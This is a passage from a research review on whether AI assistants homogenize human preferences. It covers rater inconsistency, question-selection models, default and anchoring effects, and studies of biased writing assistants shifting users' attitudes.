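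Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) focuses on value-laden and controversial topics. It contains AI responses rated by 1,500 English-speaking people from many countries, and links each rating to a profile of the rater. *PluriHarms* (2026) collects US participants' judgments of how harmful various prompts are. It was designed to capture disagreement as well as consensus, and it found that personalized models predicted people's judgments better than models of the consensus did.

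In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The AI's responses were identical in only 65 of these pairs. In the others, the rater may have liked one response better. In 44 of the 65, the responses also came from the same model, and their ratings differed by 15 to 90 points.

Of the 44 cases, 25 were classified as non-attitudes. In one of these, a person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were constructed preferences. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received ratings of 87 and 54, and a rater could see that answer as balanced or evasive. Four cases were measurement artifacts, and only one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled preference.

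This classification relied on the researchers' own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They thought nobody could have one about a greeting, so it's unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

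The PluriHarms analysis tested the effect of wording on ratings with seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which the researchers considered equivalent. Ratings of the equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

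The effect of wording on the average rating differed from pair to pair. For the reactor prompts, the average was 80 with one wording and 65 with the other, so the wording pushed people in a common direction. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22 percent of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the individual changes cancelled out, as noise would. Both conclusions depend on the prompts in each pair being equivalent. A single researcher made that judgment, and a rater might reasonably see a difference between ignoring a reactor's alarms and suppressing its automatic shutdown.

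### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the overall judgment of what is harmful. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each person's ratings within each theme. They divided that variance by the variance expected from random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than a random selection of their ratings.

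They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. The detailed results instead give 13.2 points as the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the two halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The flips concern small panels like those common in RLHF. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half.

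The more consistent annotators also rated prompts as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness, since symmetrical noise would not move the average. But their measure compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme, not repeated ratings of one prompt. Those prompts can range from mild to dangerous, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will also have a high ratio and appear inconsistent. Filtering could then remove careful people along with careless ones. It could itself homogenize the recorded preferences if the raters it removes sincerely hold more permissive views.

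Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model, and they leave open how common these problems are across RLHF. They also accept much of the case for stable preferences. Raters comparing a clearly better answer with a clearly worse one probably do have a preference to report. Even in PluriHarms, most people's ratings within a theme were more alike than random groups of their ratings. Someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. The doubts apply mainly to abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden judgments, where people's values are also most likely to differ.

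Inconsistency can make people look more diverse than they are. Suppose everyone thinks an answer deserves 60, but each rating is 20 points too high or too low at random. The data will show two groups, one at 40 and one at 80. A system built to respect different values might give each group its own model, although a second round of ratings would put about half the people in the other group. If an assistant then suggested 60 and everybody accepted, the ratings would converge even though people had never really disagreed. To show that a fall in the spread of answers is homogenization, researchers also need to know how much of the original spread would have remained if the same people had been asked again.

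## Which questions are asked and which answers are guessed

A traveller may know that she hates early starts and still get a plan full of them because the assistant never asked. An assistant can't ask about every preference, so it has to guess some of them. Query selection is the rule for deciding what to ask next and when to stop, so it also determines which preferences are left to guess.

### Choosing the next question

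A hypothetical assistant plans trips for two types of traveller, those who like comfort and those on a budget. Because 90 percent of past customers were the comfort type, it assumes a 90 percent chance that a new traveller is the comfort type before she has answered anything. This estimate is its prior. Each trip involves ten yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to take a taxi from the airport. Comfort travellers usually say yes and budget travellers usually say no, but on each decision a traveller has a 10 percent chance of going against her type.

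Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain the assistant is about her type. With two types, it is 0 bits when the assistant is certain and 1 bit when both types are equally likely. At 90 to 10 it is 0.47 bits. A useful question is one whose answer should reduce entropy a lot on average, and the formula for expected information gain puts a number on this:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) × H(θ | y, q)

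Here θ is what the assistant is inferring (the traveller's type), q is the question and y is a possible answer. For each answer, the formula multiplies the entropy that would remain by the chance of getting that answer. It then subtracts the sum of these products from the current entropy to get the expected gain.

In the taxi question, the assistant's estimated probability of a yes is 82 percent. A yes raises the probability of the comfort type to almost 99 percent and leaves 0.10 bits of entropy. A no is nine times as likely from a budget traveller as from a comfort traveller, which cancels the initial nine-to-one odds in favour of comfort. This makes the two types equally likely and leaves 1 bit of entropy. On average 0.26 bits remain, so the expected gain is 0.21 bits. If the two types were equally common at the start, the expected gain from the same question would be 0.53 bits.

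The news recommender that Handa and colleagues built uses this formula to choose each pair of imaginary articles, and recalculates it after every answer.

Questions that divide the population score high under this formula. If everyone answers truthfully, a yes-or-no question gains 1 bit when half of all people would say yes, but only 0.14 bits when one person in fifty would. A question about bathhouses will therefore come late, if at all, unless the answer also predicts other preferences. The formula also leaves out how much a wrong guess would matter. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who ask an assistant about a headache. One is a marathon runner who wants ibuprofen. The other is pregnant and should avoid it, but doesn't know that and so won't mention the pregnancy. If few people who ask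 about headaches are pregnant, a question about pregnancy would be expected to yield little information, even though a wrong guess could do harm.

The assistant also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Handa and colleagues gave people five minutes, and Pep, the system that Bose and colleagues built, asks five questions. An assistant could instead stop once it is sure enough, say 95 percent. A traveller who says yes to the taxi would then get no more questions, while one who says no would get at least one more. This saves most people time, but one budget traveller in ten wants the taxi. The assistant would stop after her first answer and fill in her other nine decisions as though she liked comfort, getting about eight of them wrong.

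Early stopping also affects which kind of detail is lost. The film recommender that Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained asks about genre before favourite directors. If it stops early, it has to guess the directors, and it may well make the same guess for everyone who likes thrillers.

### Filling in the gaps

Pep predicts a new user's whole preference profile from her answers to five questions. It does this by learning from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. A language model then writes a response to match the predicted profile. Bose and colleagues tested Pep on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with simulated users who differed in how they wanted solutions explained. Each problem came with 20 to 30 criteria, such as tone or level of detail, and a typical user cared about two to four of them.

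Bose and colleagues scored responses on a scale from 0, for a generic response, to 100, for one based on full knowledge of the user's profile. Pep averaged between 77 and 87, depending on the type of problem. Responses for the average user, with no questions asked, averaged between 72 and 82, so the five questions added only four to six points. A developer who saw these scores might decide that the questions weren't worth asking, and the system would then use the same average profile for every user with a given problem.

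The inferences Pep draws from the answers matter more than which questions it picks. Its chosen questions closed 24 percent of the gap between the average-user response and full knowledge, compared with 21 percent for random questions. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations between preferences, so that Pep could not use an answer to infer the user's other preferences, asking questions barely helped.

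Filling gaps from people who gave similar answers preserves more differences than filling them from the average. In one example, a user who wanted a casual explanation and a user who wanted a formal one each had three preferences to discover. Pep changed its questions after the first answer and found all three for both users. A language model that Bose and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning asked both users the same five questions and found at most one preference for each. On the mathematical problems, this model asked everyone the same questions. A fixed list of questions can still tell people apart, but a list of only five will miss most of what is unusual about a person.

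A system cannot learn some preferences, however well it chooses its questions. Bose and colleagues dropped criteria that three or fewer users held, because there was too little data on them. The news recommender uses a fixed list of ten features, so it cannot distinguish two readers who differ only on something outside that list.

Removing the fixed list of features doesn't fully solve this. Handa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with open-ended questions and no such list, and concluded that it relied too much on its own expectations about users. One participant complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

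### When the best policy is to ask nothing

Park and colleagues analyse when a question is worth asking. The two types of traveller above come from their model, which has ten features, 90 percent of users in the majority and a 10 percent chance of departing from type. A user gains one point for each decision the assistant gets right and loses one point for each question she has to answer.

The assistant gets its highest expected score by asking nothing and guessing that every traveller wants comfort on every decision. Each guess is right for 82 percent of travellers, so the expected score is 8.2. If the assistant asks one question, it knows one decision for certain and guesses nine, and the expected score falls to 7.38. The answer can't improve the other nine guesses, because a yes confirms what the assistant already believed and a no makes both possible guesses equally likely to be right.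 Even a question that revealed the traveller's type would leave nine guesses at 90 percent accuracy, for a score of 8.1.

Every traveller then gets the same plan. It is right about nine of ten decisions for a comfort traveller and wrong about nine of ten for a budget traveller. Two travellers picked at random would differ on about three decisions if asked, but their plans are identical. This happens without anyone changing their preferences or stating any.

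The next table follows from the same model. It assumes that the assistant sticks with comfort when the odds are even.

| Questions | Right for a comfort traveller | Right for a budget traveller | Average | Average minus cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 8.20 | 8.20 |
| 1 | 9.10 | 1.90 | 8.38 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 9.14 | 7.98 | 9.02 | 7.02 |

Asking two questions would raise the number of correct decisions for a budget traveller from one to about eight. The same questions would barely help a comfort traveller and would lower her score by two points, and there are nine comfort travellers for every budget traveller. An assistant that maximizes the average score will therefore skip the questions and leave budget travellers with a bad plan, even without any bias against them.

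The extreme result depends heavily on the penalty for each question. A one-point penalty makes answering a question as bad as a wrong decision. If the penalty were less than about 0.41 points, asking two questions would beat asking none. Tapping a button seems much less of a nuisance than ending up in the wrong hotel, so the extreme result may be rare in travel planning. It is more plausible for small requests, such as a short email, where answering questions could take as long as fixing the draft. Park and colleagues also assume that the assistant knows exactly how preferences are distributed and that users can't correct its output. A budget traveller who can reply "cheaper, please" will do better than in the model.

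Whether the assistant should ask anything also depends on the population. With two equally common types, the first question raises the expected score from 5 to 7.38, so the assistant asks it. But if travellers differ from their type often enough, asking nothing is best even when the two types are equally common, because one answer reveals little about the others.

### Fairness and variety

An assistant could aim for something other than the highest average. Park and colleagues use a welfare measure with a setting, γ, for inequality aversion. At γ = 0, it adds up everyone's scores. As γ rises, it gives more weight to people with low scores, until only the worst-off count.

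They tried this on real preferences, using a dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They treated each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, and simulated a system that asks about some kinds and guesses the others. Each question carried a penalty of 0.3 points. The best number of questions was 4 at γ = 0, 9 at γ = 5 and 10 at γ = 10, so with enough weight on the people the system served worst, it was best to ask everyone about all ten kinds.

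Park and colleagues show that fairer systems don't always produce more varied results. They return to the two-type model, with equally common types, 25 features and a full point per question. As γ rises from 2 to 5 and then to 10, the best number of questions rises from 4 to 6, then falls to 2. The variety of the outputs, measured by entropy, rises from 1.23 to 2.42 bits, then falls to 1.50.

Variety falls again because questions take points from everyone, including the worst-off. At high γ, hedging, which means giving people a mixture of both types' choices, can protect them from a terrible result while losing fewer points than asking would. Nobody gets a plan that is wrong about everything, but many people get a similar compromise. The sushi questions took away so few points that someone who answered all ten still ended with 7, so asking remained the better protection. A company that wants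 its assistant to treat minorities fairly could therefore end up with more varied plans or more uniform ones, depending on how burdensome its questions are.

### When preferences change during questioning

Active learning systems choose each question based on earlier answers, so they rely on those answers being a good guide to what the person wants now. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues questioned whether this holds for moral judgments, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Active learning usually assumes that preferences are stable and unaffected by question order, and surveys give plenty of reason to doubt the second assumption. Keswani and colleagues cite a study of kidney decisions in which, for some repeated pairs of patients, 10 to 18 percent of answers differed from the participant's usual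 choice.

The simulated people weighed the features of each patient and chose the patient with the higher total. Either an active learner or a random procedure selected up to 50 comparisons for each person to answer. Partway through, the person's weights changed, to represent preferences that settle as people think about a problem. This change is cruder than a true order effect.

When the patients had five features and people's preferences changed after ten comparisons, the better of two active learners recovered quickly, in some cases overtaking random questioning within ten more comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active learners often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session. They had chosen their earlier questions to fit preferences the person no longer held. Active learning also lost much of its advantage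 when people's weights fluctuated from one question to the next, or when people cared about several features that the system left out. It coped well with ordinary answering mistakes.

Keswani and colleagues measured accuracy, and an inaccurate estimate of one person's values is not necessarily similar to the estimates for other people. Errors would tend to make the estimates more alike if the system started from a population average, as Pep does, because uninformative answers leave an estimate close to where it began. Errors of the kind they simulated could equally scatter the estimates at random, making people look more different than they are.

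### What AI questions draw out

So far, this report has compared what a system learns with everything it could have learned. But people also leave things out when they describe their own preferences. If AI questions draw out more than people would volunteer, they could preserve differences that self-description would lose.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared ways of eliciting preferences from 388 participants. Some participants described their preferences in writing, while others answered GPT-4's open-ended or yes-or-no questions or judged examples it gave them. Li and colleagues call this kind of questioning by a language model generative active task elicitation (GATE). Everyone had up to five minutes. The topics were news articles, the ethics of stealing a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Participants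 then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict each person's judgments from what that person had said earlier.

Open-ended questions led to better predictions than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and did about as well for the ethics of stealing bread. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing descriptions. The descriptions also left out more than participants realized. When people rated how well their descriptions of their reading tastes covered what mattered, on a scale from 1 to 7, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw the actual articles.

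Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed what people thought. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after writing a description with the share who did so after talking to GPT-4, and they saw no shift. Equal shares of yes-or-no answers also mean equal spread, so this is direct evidence against homogenization of people's own judgments. However, only about 30 people per subject wrote descriptions. Each of their shares could easily be off by nine percentage points or more, so the comparison could miss a modest narrowing.

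The experiment used a GPT-4 model from 2023, and other models may produce different questions. When Li and colleagues tried an open model, Mixtral, its questions tended to stay on the first interest a user mentioned. One person said they liked post-apocalyptic fiction and got question after question about it. When they asked to talk about running instead, they were asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies. Such a user has revealed one taste in detail, and the system has to guess the others.

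Interviews can also bring out differences that fixed answers hide. For *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview 571 people in Germany about migration, by voice or text, and then gave them the migration questions from a major German election survey. The interviews turned up considerations that the survey questions missed. Groups with similar attitudes on the survey scales sometimes thought about migration in markedly different ways. Wuttke and colleagues imagine three people with the same anti-immigration score. One worries about housing in her city, another separates "sustainable" from "excessive" immigration while speaking warmly of immigrant colleagues, and a third has absorbed a view from her family. A system that stored only the score would treat all three the same.

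An AI interviewer may not ask the follow-up questions needed to find such differences. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice version of GPT-4o interviewed 15 people, nearly all undergraduates, about their use of AI. Only 21 of its 428 turns asked for an example or more detail about something the person had said. That is 9.1 percent of the turns that contained a question. The model had instructions to ask one question at a time, but 28.7 percent of its questioning turns contained several, and people often answered the first and skipped the rest. An assistant that asked questions this way while planning a trip would have to guess more of the traveler's preferences.

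Zhang and colleagues treat the scarcity of follow-ups as a rough indication, because it takes judgment to decide whether a question deepens an earlier answer or moves the interview along. They also tested only one model, with a simple prompt. Wuttke and colleagues had the opposite problem when they tried GPT-5 before their study. It asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. How deeply an AI interviewer probes seems to depend heavily on the model and its instructions, so a developer can change it.

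### What people do after answering

Being asked also affects how closely people check the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as buying a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each task had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a matter of taste. For example, the user needed the lock installed within a week but could install it herself or hire someone. Half the participants first answered questions about their tastes on two of the three parts. The others got a recommendation straight away, with matters of taste settled at random. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the requirements.

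Participants who had answered questions accepted 60 percent of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46 percent in the other group. Some of this difference reflects a better fit, since they requested changes because of taste in 11 percent of cases rather than 19. But they also accepted 52 percent of faulty recommendations rather than 39, and spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation rather than 81.

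People who answered the assistant's questions were more lenient, but mostly about subjects it had already raised. They accepted a faulty part 72 percent of the time when the assistant had asked about it and 59 percent of the time when it hadn't. People who answered no questions accepted faulty parts 57 percent of the time. The results therefore give little support to the worry that people who check less after answering questions also let through the assistant's guesses about everything it didn't ask.

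Participants could find these faults by checking the plan against a list of written requirements. A guess that reflects other people's tastes is harder to notice because nothing about it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues also varied the unasked preferences at random from person to person, whereas a commercial assistant would be more likely to make its usual guess for everyone, so the plans people accepted would have more in common.

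## Suggested answers and defaults

When an assistant drafts an itinerary, each detail is a default that stands unless the traveller changes it. Each is also a suggested answer, which she may take as advice. Psychologists studied defaults on enrolment forms and websites before chatbots existed, and their results give some idea of how much such drafts could make people alike.

### Why people keep defaults

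Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, give three reasons why defaults affect choices. Changing a default takes effort, including the effort of facing an unpleasant decision. People may read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The default can also act as a reference point, so that changing it feels like giving something up, and people generally mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. For example, two people deciding about organ donation may both consider the satisfaction of helping others and the idea of their bodies staying intact. The one who starts as a non-donor gives more weight to her body staying intact, which she would give up by donating, while the one who starts as a donor gives more weight to the satisfaction, which she would give up by opting out.

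These reasons have different consequences for homogenization. A traveller who keeps an eight o'clock start because she can't be bothered to change it still dislikes early mornings, even though her plan now resembles other people's. Her profile will resemble theirs too if the assistant saves the plan. If she takes the early start as advice, she may come to believe that the temples are quieter then, which could well be true. If a later start now feels like losing a morning in Kyoto, her preference itself depends on the draft.

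Johnson and Goldstein tested the effect of defaults by asking 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were not donors unless they signed up. Another imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they opted out, and a third group had to choose with no default. Agreement was 42 percent when the default was not to donate, 82 percent when it was to donate and 79 percent when there was no default. People could change their answer with one click, so physical effort explains little of the difference.

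*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The effect varied widely, with uptake clearly rising in 46 datasets, clearly falling in two and showing no reliable change in the other ten. Defaults had more influence on consumer choices than on other kinds, which is relevant to assistants that plan trips and shop. They also had more influence when people were likely to see them as advice or as the status quo. Ease of switching made no detectable difference, but few studies had varied it. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

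The 27-point figure is the average difference between two opposite defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded comparisons with questions that had no default, so the average doesn't measure how far either default moves people from what they would otherwise have said. In the organ-donation experiment, nearly all of the 40-point gap between defaults came from the default of not donating.

### When a default increases disagreement

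A default can move many people and still leave them no more alike. The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree depends on how evenly they are divided:

| Question about organ donation | Would donate | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Default is not to donate | 42% | 49% |
| No default | 79% | 33% |
| Default is to donate | 82% | 30% |

Compared with asking the question with no default, making donation the default had little effect. Making non-donation the default raised disagreement by about half, because it moved people from a large majority to the minority. The donation default looks strongly homogenizing only when compared with the non-donation default, since disagreement is 30 percent under the first and 49 percent under the second.

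A strong enough default can produce near-unanimity even when most people would choose the opposite. If 79 percent would donate when asked outright, a non-donor default makes recorded choices more uniform once fewer than 21 percent end up as donors. Johnson and Goldstein's figures for European countries suggest how this could happen. In Denmark, where people had to sign up, only about 4 percent had, so two randomly chosen Danes would have differed on the register about 8 percent of the time. In France, where people had to opt out, the record was nearly uniform in the opposite direction, with more than 99 percent counted as consenting.

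The register exaggerates how alike people's wishes were because it counts silence as an answer. When Virginia required people to choose, more than 24 percent declined to state a preference. Actual donations also differed far less between opt-out and opt-in rules than recorded consent did. After allowing for differences such as religion and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in rules. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum's 2020 review, *Does changing defaults save lives?*, also found higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under opt-out rules, but describes the default as one factor among many.

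Different defaults for different groups can keep a population's choices varied without that variety reflecting what its members want. Johnson and Goldstein describe how New Jersey and Pennsylvania offered drivers the same choice between a cheap insurance policy with a limited right to sue and a more expensive one with a full right. In New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, 79 percent of drivers had it, while 70 percent of Pennsylvania drivers had the full right, which was the default there. At these rates, two drivers picked at random would have different policies 33 percent of the time if both were from New Jersey, 42 percent if both were from Pennsylvania, and 50 percent if they came from a pool with equal numbers from each state. Much of the variety in that pool would come from where people lived. Rival assistants with different defaults could similarly make travellers' plans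 depend on which app they had installed.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a default can draw people away from both higher and lower answers. One American company raised its default pension contribution from zero to 3 percent of pay. Johnson and Goldstein report that the share of new employees saving anything rose from 31 to 86 percent, though *The Limits of Defaults* puts the rate without the default at 50 percent. But fewer people chose to save more than 3 percent. Some who would have saved nothing and some who would have saved more ended up with the same contribution.

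This differs from the earlier model in which everyone moves part of the way toward a suggestion, because people often keep a default exactly or reject it completely. Let m be the share who keep it whatever they would otherwise have chosen, and D the distance between the default and the average preference. If those people are a random sample of the population, then

new variance = (1 − m) × old variance + m(1 − m)D²

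Suppose the default equals the average preference. If 30 percent of people adopt it exactly and the rest keep their original preferences, 70 percent of the variance remains. If everyone instead moves 30 percent of the way toward it, only 49 percent remains, even though the average person has moved equally far in both cases. A default far from the average preference can also create a second cluster when some people adopt it exactly. If 30 percent do, total variance rises once the default is more than about 1.2 standard deviations from the average.

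### Showing people a number before they rate

Many websites show a predicted or average rating before asking people for their own. This number can act as an anchor: people start from it and don't adjust far enough. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 206 people who all watched the same sitcom episode. The researchers showed most of them a made-up rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of five, and presented it as a recommender system's prediction for them.

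People who saw the high number before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, and those who saw the low number gave it 2.78. People who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The effect was about as large when people saw the number after watching, so the number probably influenced how they rated the episode more than how they experienced it. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, too small to distinguish from chance, so people seem to have treated the number partly as evidence about the show.

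The published standard deviations also let us check whether the ratings became more alike. The variance was 0.96 among people who saw no prediction, and it also averaged 0.96 within the high and low groups that saw a prediction from the supposedly reliable system before watching. If everyone in those groups had moved the same fraction of the way toward the number they saw, the observed shift in averages implies that the variance would have fallen to about 0.56. Among those who saw the number after watching, the variance was 0.64, a third lower than with no prediction. Each group had only about 30 people, so neither result is precise, but the experiment gives much stronger evidence that ratings shifted than that they became more alike.

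Adomavicius and colleagues then had 61 people rate jokes, this time with predictions from a real recommender system, some of which they altered. Each extra star in the displayed prediction raised people's ratings by about 0.35 stars. Ratings also stayed somewhat closer to the system's original predictions when people saw a prediction. The variance of the difference between the two was about a fifth lower than for jokes shown without one. If every rating had moved 35% of the way toward the prediction, that variance would have fallen by more than half. The comparison with jokes shown without a prediction is rough, because only about half the participants rated such jokes, and they always rated them last.

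A later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), uses "preference pollution" to mean the effect of a recommendation on the rating someone gives after trying the item. The effect also appears for films and songs, and in what people will pay. When people could name their own price for a song, one extra star in the recommendation raised that price by almost 20 percent. Other users' average rating has about as much influence as a personal prediction. This matters for homogenization because the average is the same for everyone, whereas personal predictions differ.

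Preference pollution can also make a recommender system look more accurate than it is, because people's ratings move toward its predictions. A developer who then trains the system on those ratings is partly training it on its own predictions. A fairly simple remedy may be to hide the predicted scores. In the experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues review, lists of recommended items had no detectable effect on later ratings if they showed no scores. An assistant could suggest a hotel without showing a predicted rating, at least until the traveller has given her own opinion.

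### Second thoughts after an AI's answer

People may also revise an answer they have already given. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants briefly saw twelve faces and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it 33 percent of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3 percent when it agreed. In a separate experiment with no second opinion, people changed 4 percent of their answers.

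Showing everyone the same AI answer will often make their own answers more alike. Suppose 60 percent of people already agree with the AI about a picture and a third of the rest switch. Agreement with the AI rises to 73 percent, and the chance that two people disagree falls from 48 to 39 percent. If only 30 percent agreed with the AI at first, the same rate of switching would leave people almost evenly divided, so two people would be more likely to disagree than before.

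The AI also influenced people's initial answers, which they gave before seeing its answer for each picture. Glickman and Sharot had trained it on human answers that leaned slightly toward "sad", and it exaggerated this lean by calling about 65 percent of the pictures sad when only half were. Participants said "sad" 49.9 percent of the time before working with the AI, 56.3 percent while working with it, and 61.4 percent by the final block of pictures. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such drift.

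This drift moved the average, but the differences between people showed no sign of narrowing. The standard error of the average was 1.1 percentage points both before and during the work with the AI. Because the group was the same, this means people still differed about as much in how often they said "sad". We can't tell from this whether they agreed more about particular pictures, and the pictures had correct answers, whereas most questions of taste do not. But the experiment shows that people can pick up an AI's bias without becoming more alike in how often they give the answer it favors.

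### Suggested sentences and changed opinions

Autocomplete offers people an answer while they are still composing their own. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant biased for or against it. Those with an assistant were twice as likely as people writing alone to take its side, and their opinions shifted the same way. Because the two assistants took opposite sides, their users' opinions moved in opposite directions.

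Several of the same researchers ran a larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote about social issues such as the death penalty while an assistant offered biased suggestions. A survey afterwards found that their attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Most participants didn't notice the bias or its effect on them. Warning them before they wrote, or telling them about the bias afterwards, did not remove the shift.

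Some participants read the suggestions as static text instead of receiving them while they typed. Their attitudes shifted less, so exposure to the arguments can't explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the difference to people working the biased views into their own writing. But Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Seeing or rejecting a suggestion while writing may have changed which considerations came to mind for them.

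These experiments are good evidence that suggested answers can change attitudes, but only indirect evidence of homogenization. Williams-Ceci and colleagues report that participants converged with the AI, which need not bring them closer to one another. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the influence was consistent among people of all political leanings. That would fit an equal shift for everyone, though it doesn't rule out larger shifts among people who began further from the AI's position. Comparing the variance of attitudes with and without the assistant would test for homogenization directly.

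Even a lower variance on a five-point scale would not necessarily show that attitudes had converged. Suppose five people hold the attitudes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an assistant pushes everyone up by one point. The person at 5 cannot answer any higher, so the answers become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The variance falls from 2.00 to 1.36, but on a longer scale it would not have changed.

The assistant in these experiments gave everyone suggestions with the same deliberate bias. A designer could instead offer several suggestions that take different sides, but people may still favour one kind. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) had 680 Americans discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income in small groups. One version of the platform suggested replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Of the 1,197 suggestions people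 chose, 49 percent agreed, 30 percent were neutral and 21 percent disagreed. On basic income, the most political topic, 51 percent agreed.

These choices suggest that a balanced menu can still lead to unbalanced answers. They don't show that the menu made people more agreeable, because people might agree just as often when writing their own replies. About a third of those offered suggested replies never used one. In another version of the platform, where participants could chat with an AI, only 13 to 16 percent of their final comments overlapped directly with its text.

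### Similar wording and similar wishes

People can also ask an AI to polish an answer they have already written, which could make their answers sound alike while leaving their preferences as different as before. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Across datasets and models, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, but most rewrites stayed very close to the originals on a computer measure of meaning.

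Sourati and colleagues also found that after ChatGPT appeared, the variance in writing complexity fell in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, though it had already been falling in the abstracts. Changes in estimated AI use predicted later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence that AI caused the narrowing, since it compares two versions of the same texts.

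Two travellers might ask an AI to tidy their requests, one for a bathhouse and the other for a nightclub. The AI may rewrite both in the same polite, well-organized prose without changing what either traveller is asking for. Researchers who measured only style would find homogenization even though the preferences had not changed.

Wording can still affect what a system learns. Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting strengthened some of the patterns associated with writers' personal characteristics and suppressed others. An assistant that guesses a traveller's tastes from how she writes would then have less to distinguish her from other people. Rewriting can also drop details. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 made a story passage more concise by leaving out that the straps were leather and the chair was wooden. A traveller might not notice if "never before nine" became "not too early",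 but it could change her plan.

Survey researchers have a similar problem when respondents use AI to write their answers. If the AI only polishes their prose, uniform style is not evidence of uniform opinion, but if it decides what to say, the recorded opinions can change too. Suppose 60 percent of respondents support a policy, and three in ten of all respondents submit whatever the AI writes. If it always writes in favour, recorded support rises to 72 percent and the chance that two respondents' recorded answers differ falls from 48 to 40 percent. If it always writes against, recorded support falls to 42 percent and the chance that two answers differ rises slightly, to 49 percent. Respondents who only pasted the answer may not have changed their minds, but the attitude shifts that Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured suggest that some of those who wrote with the AI's help would.

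### Personalized defaults

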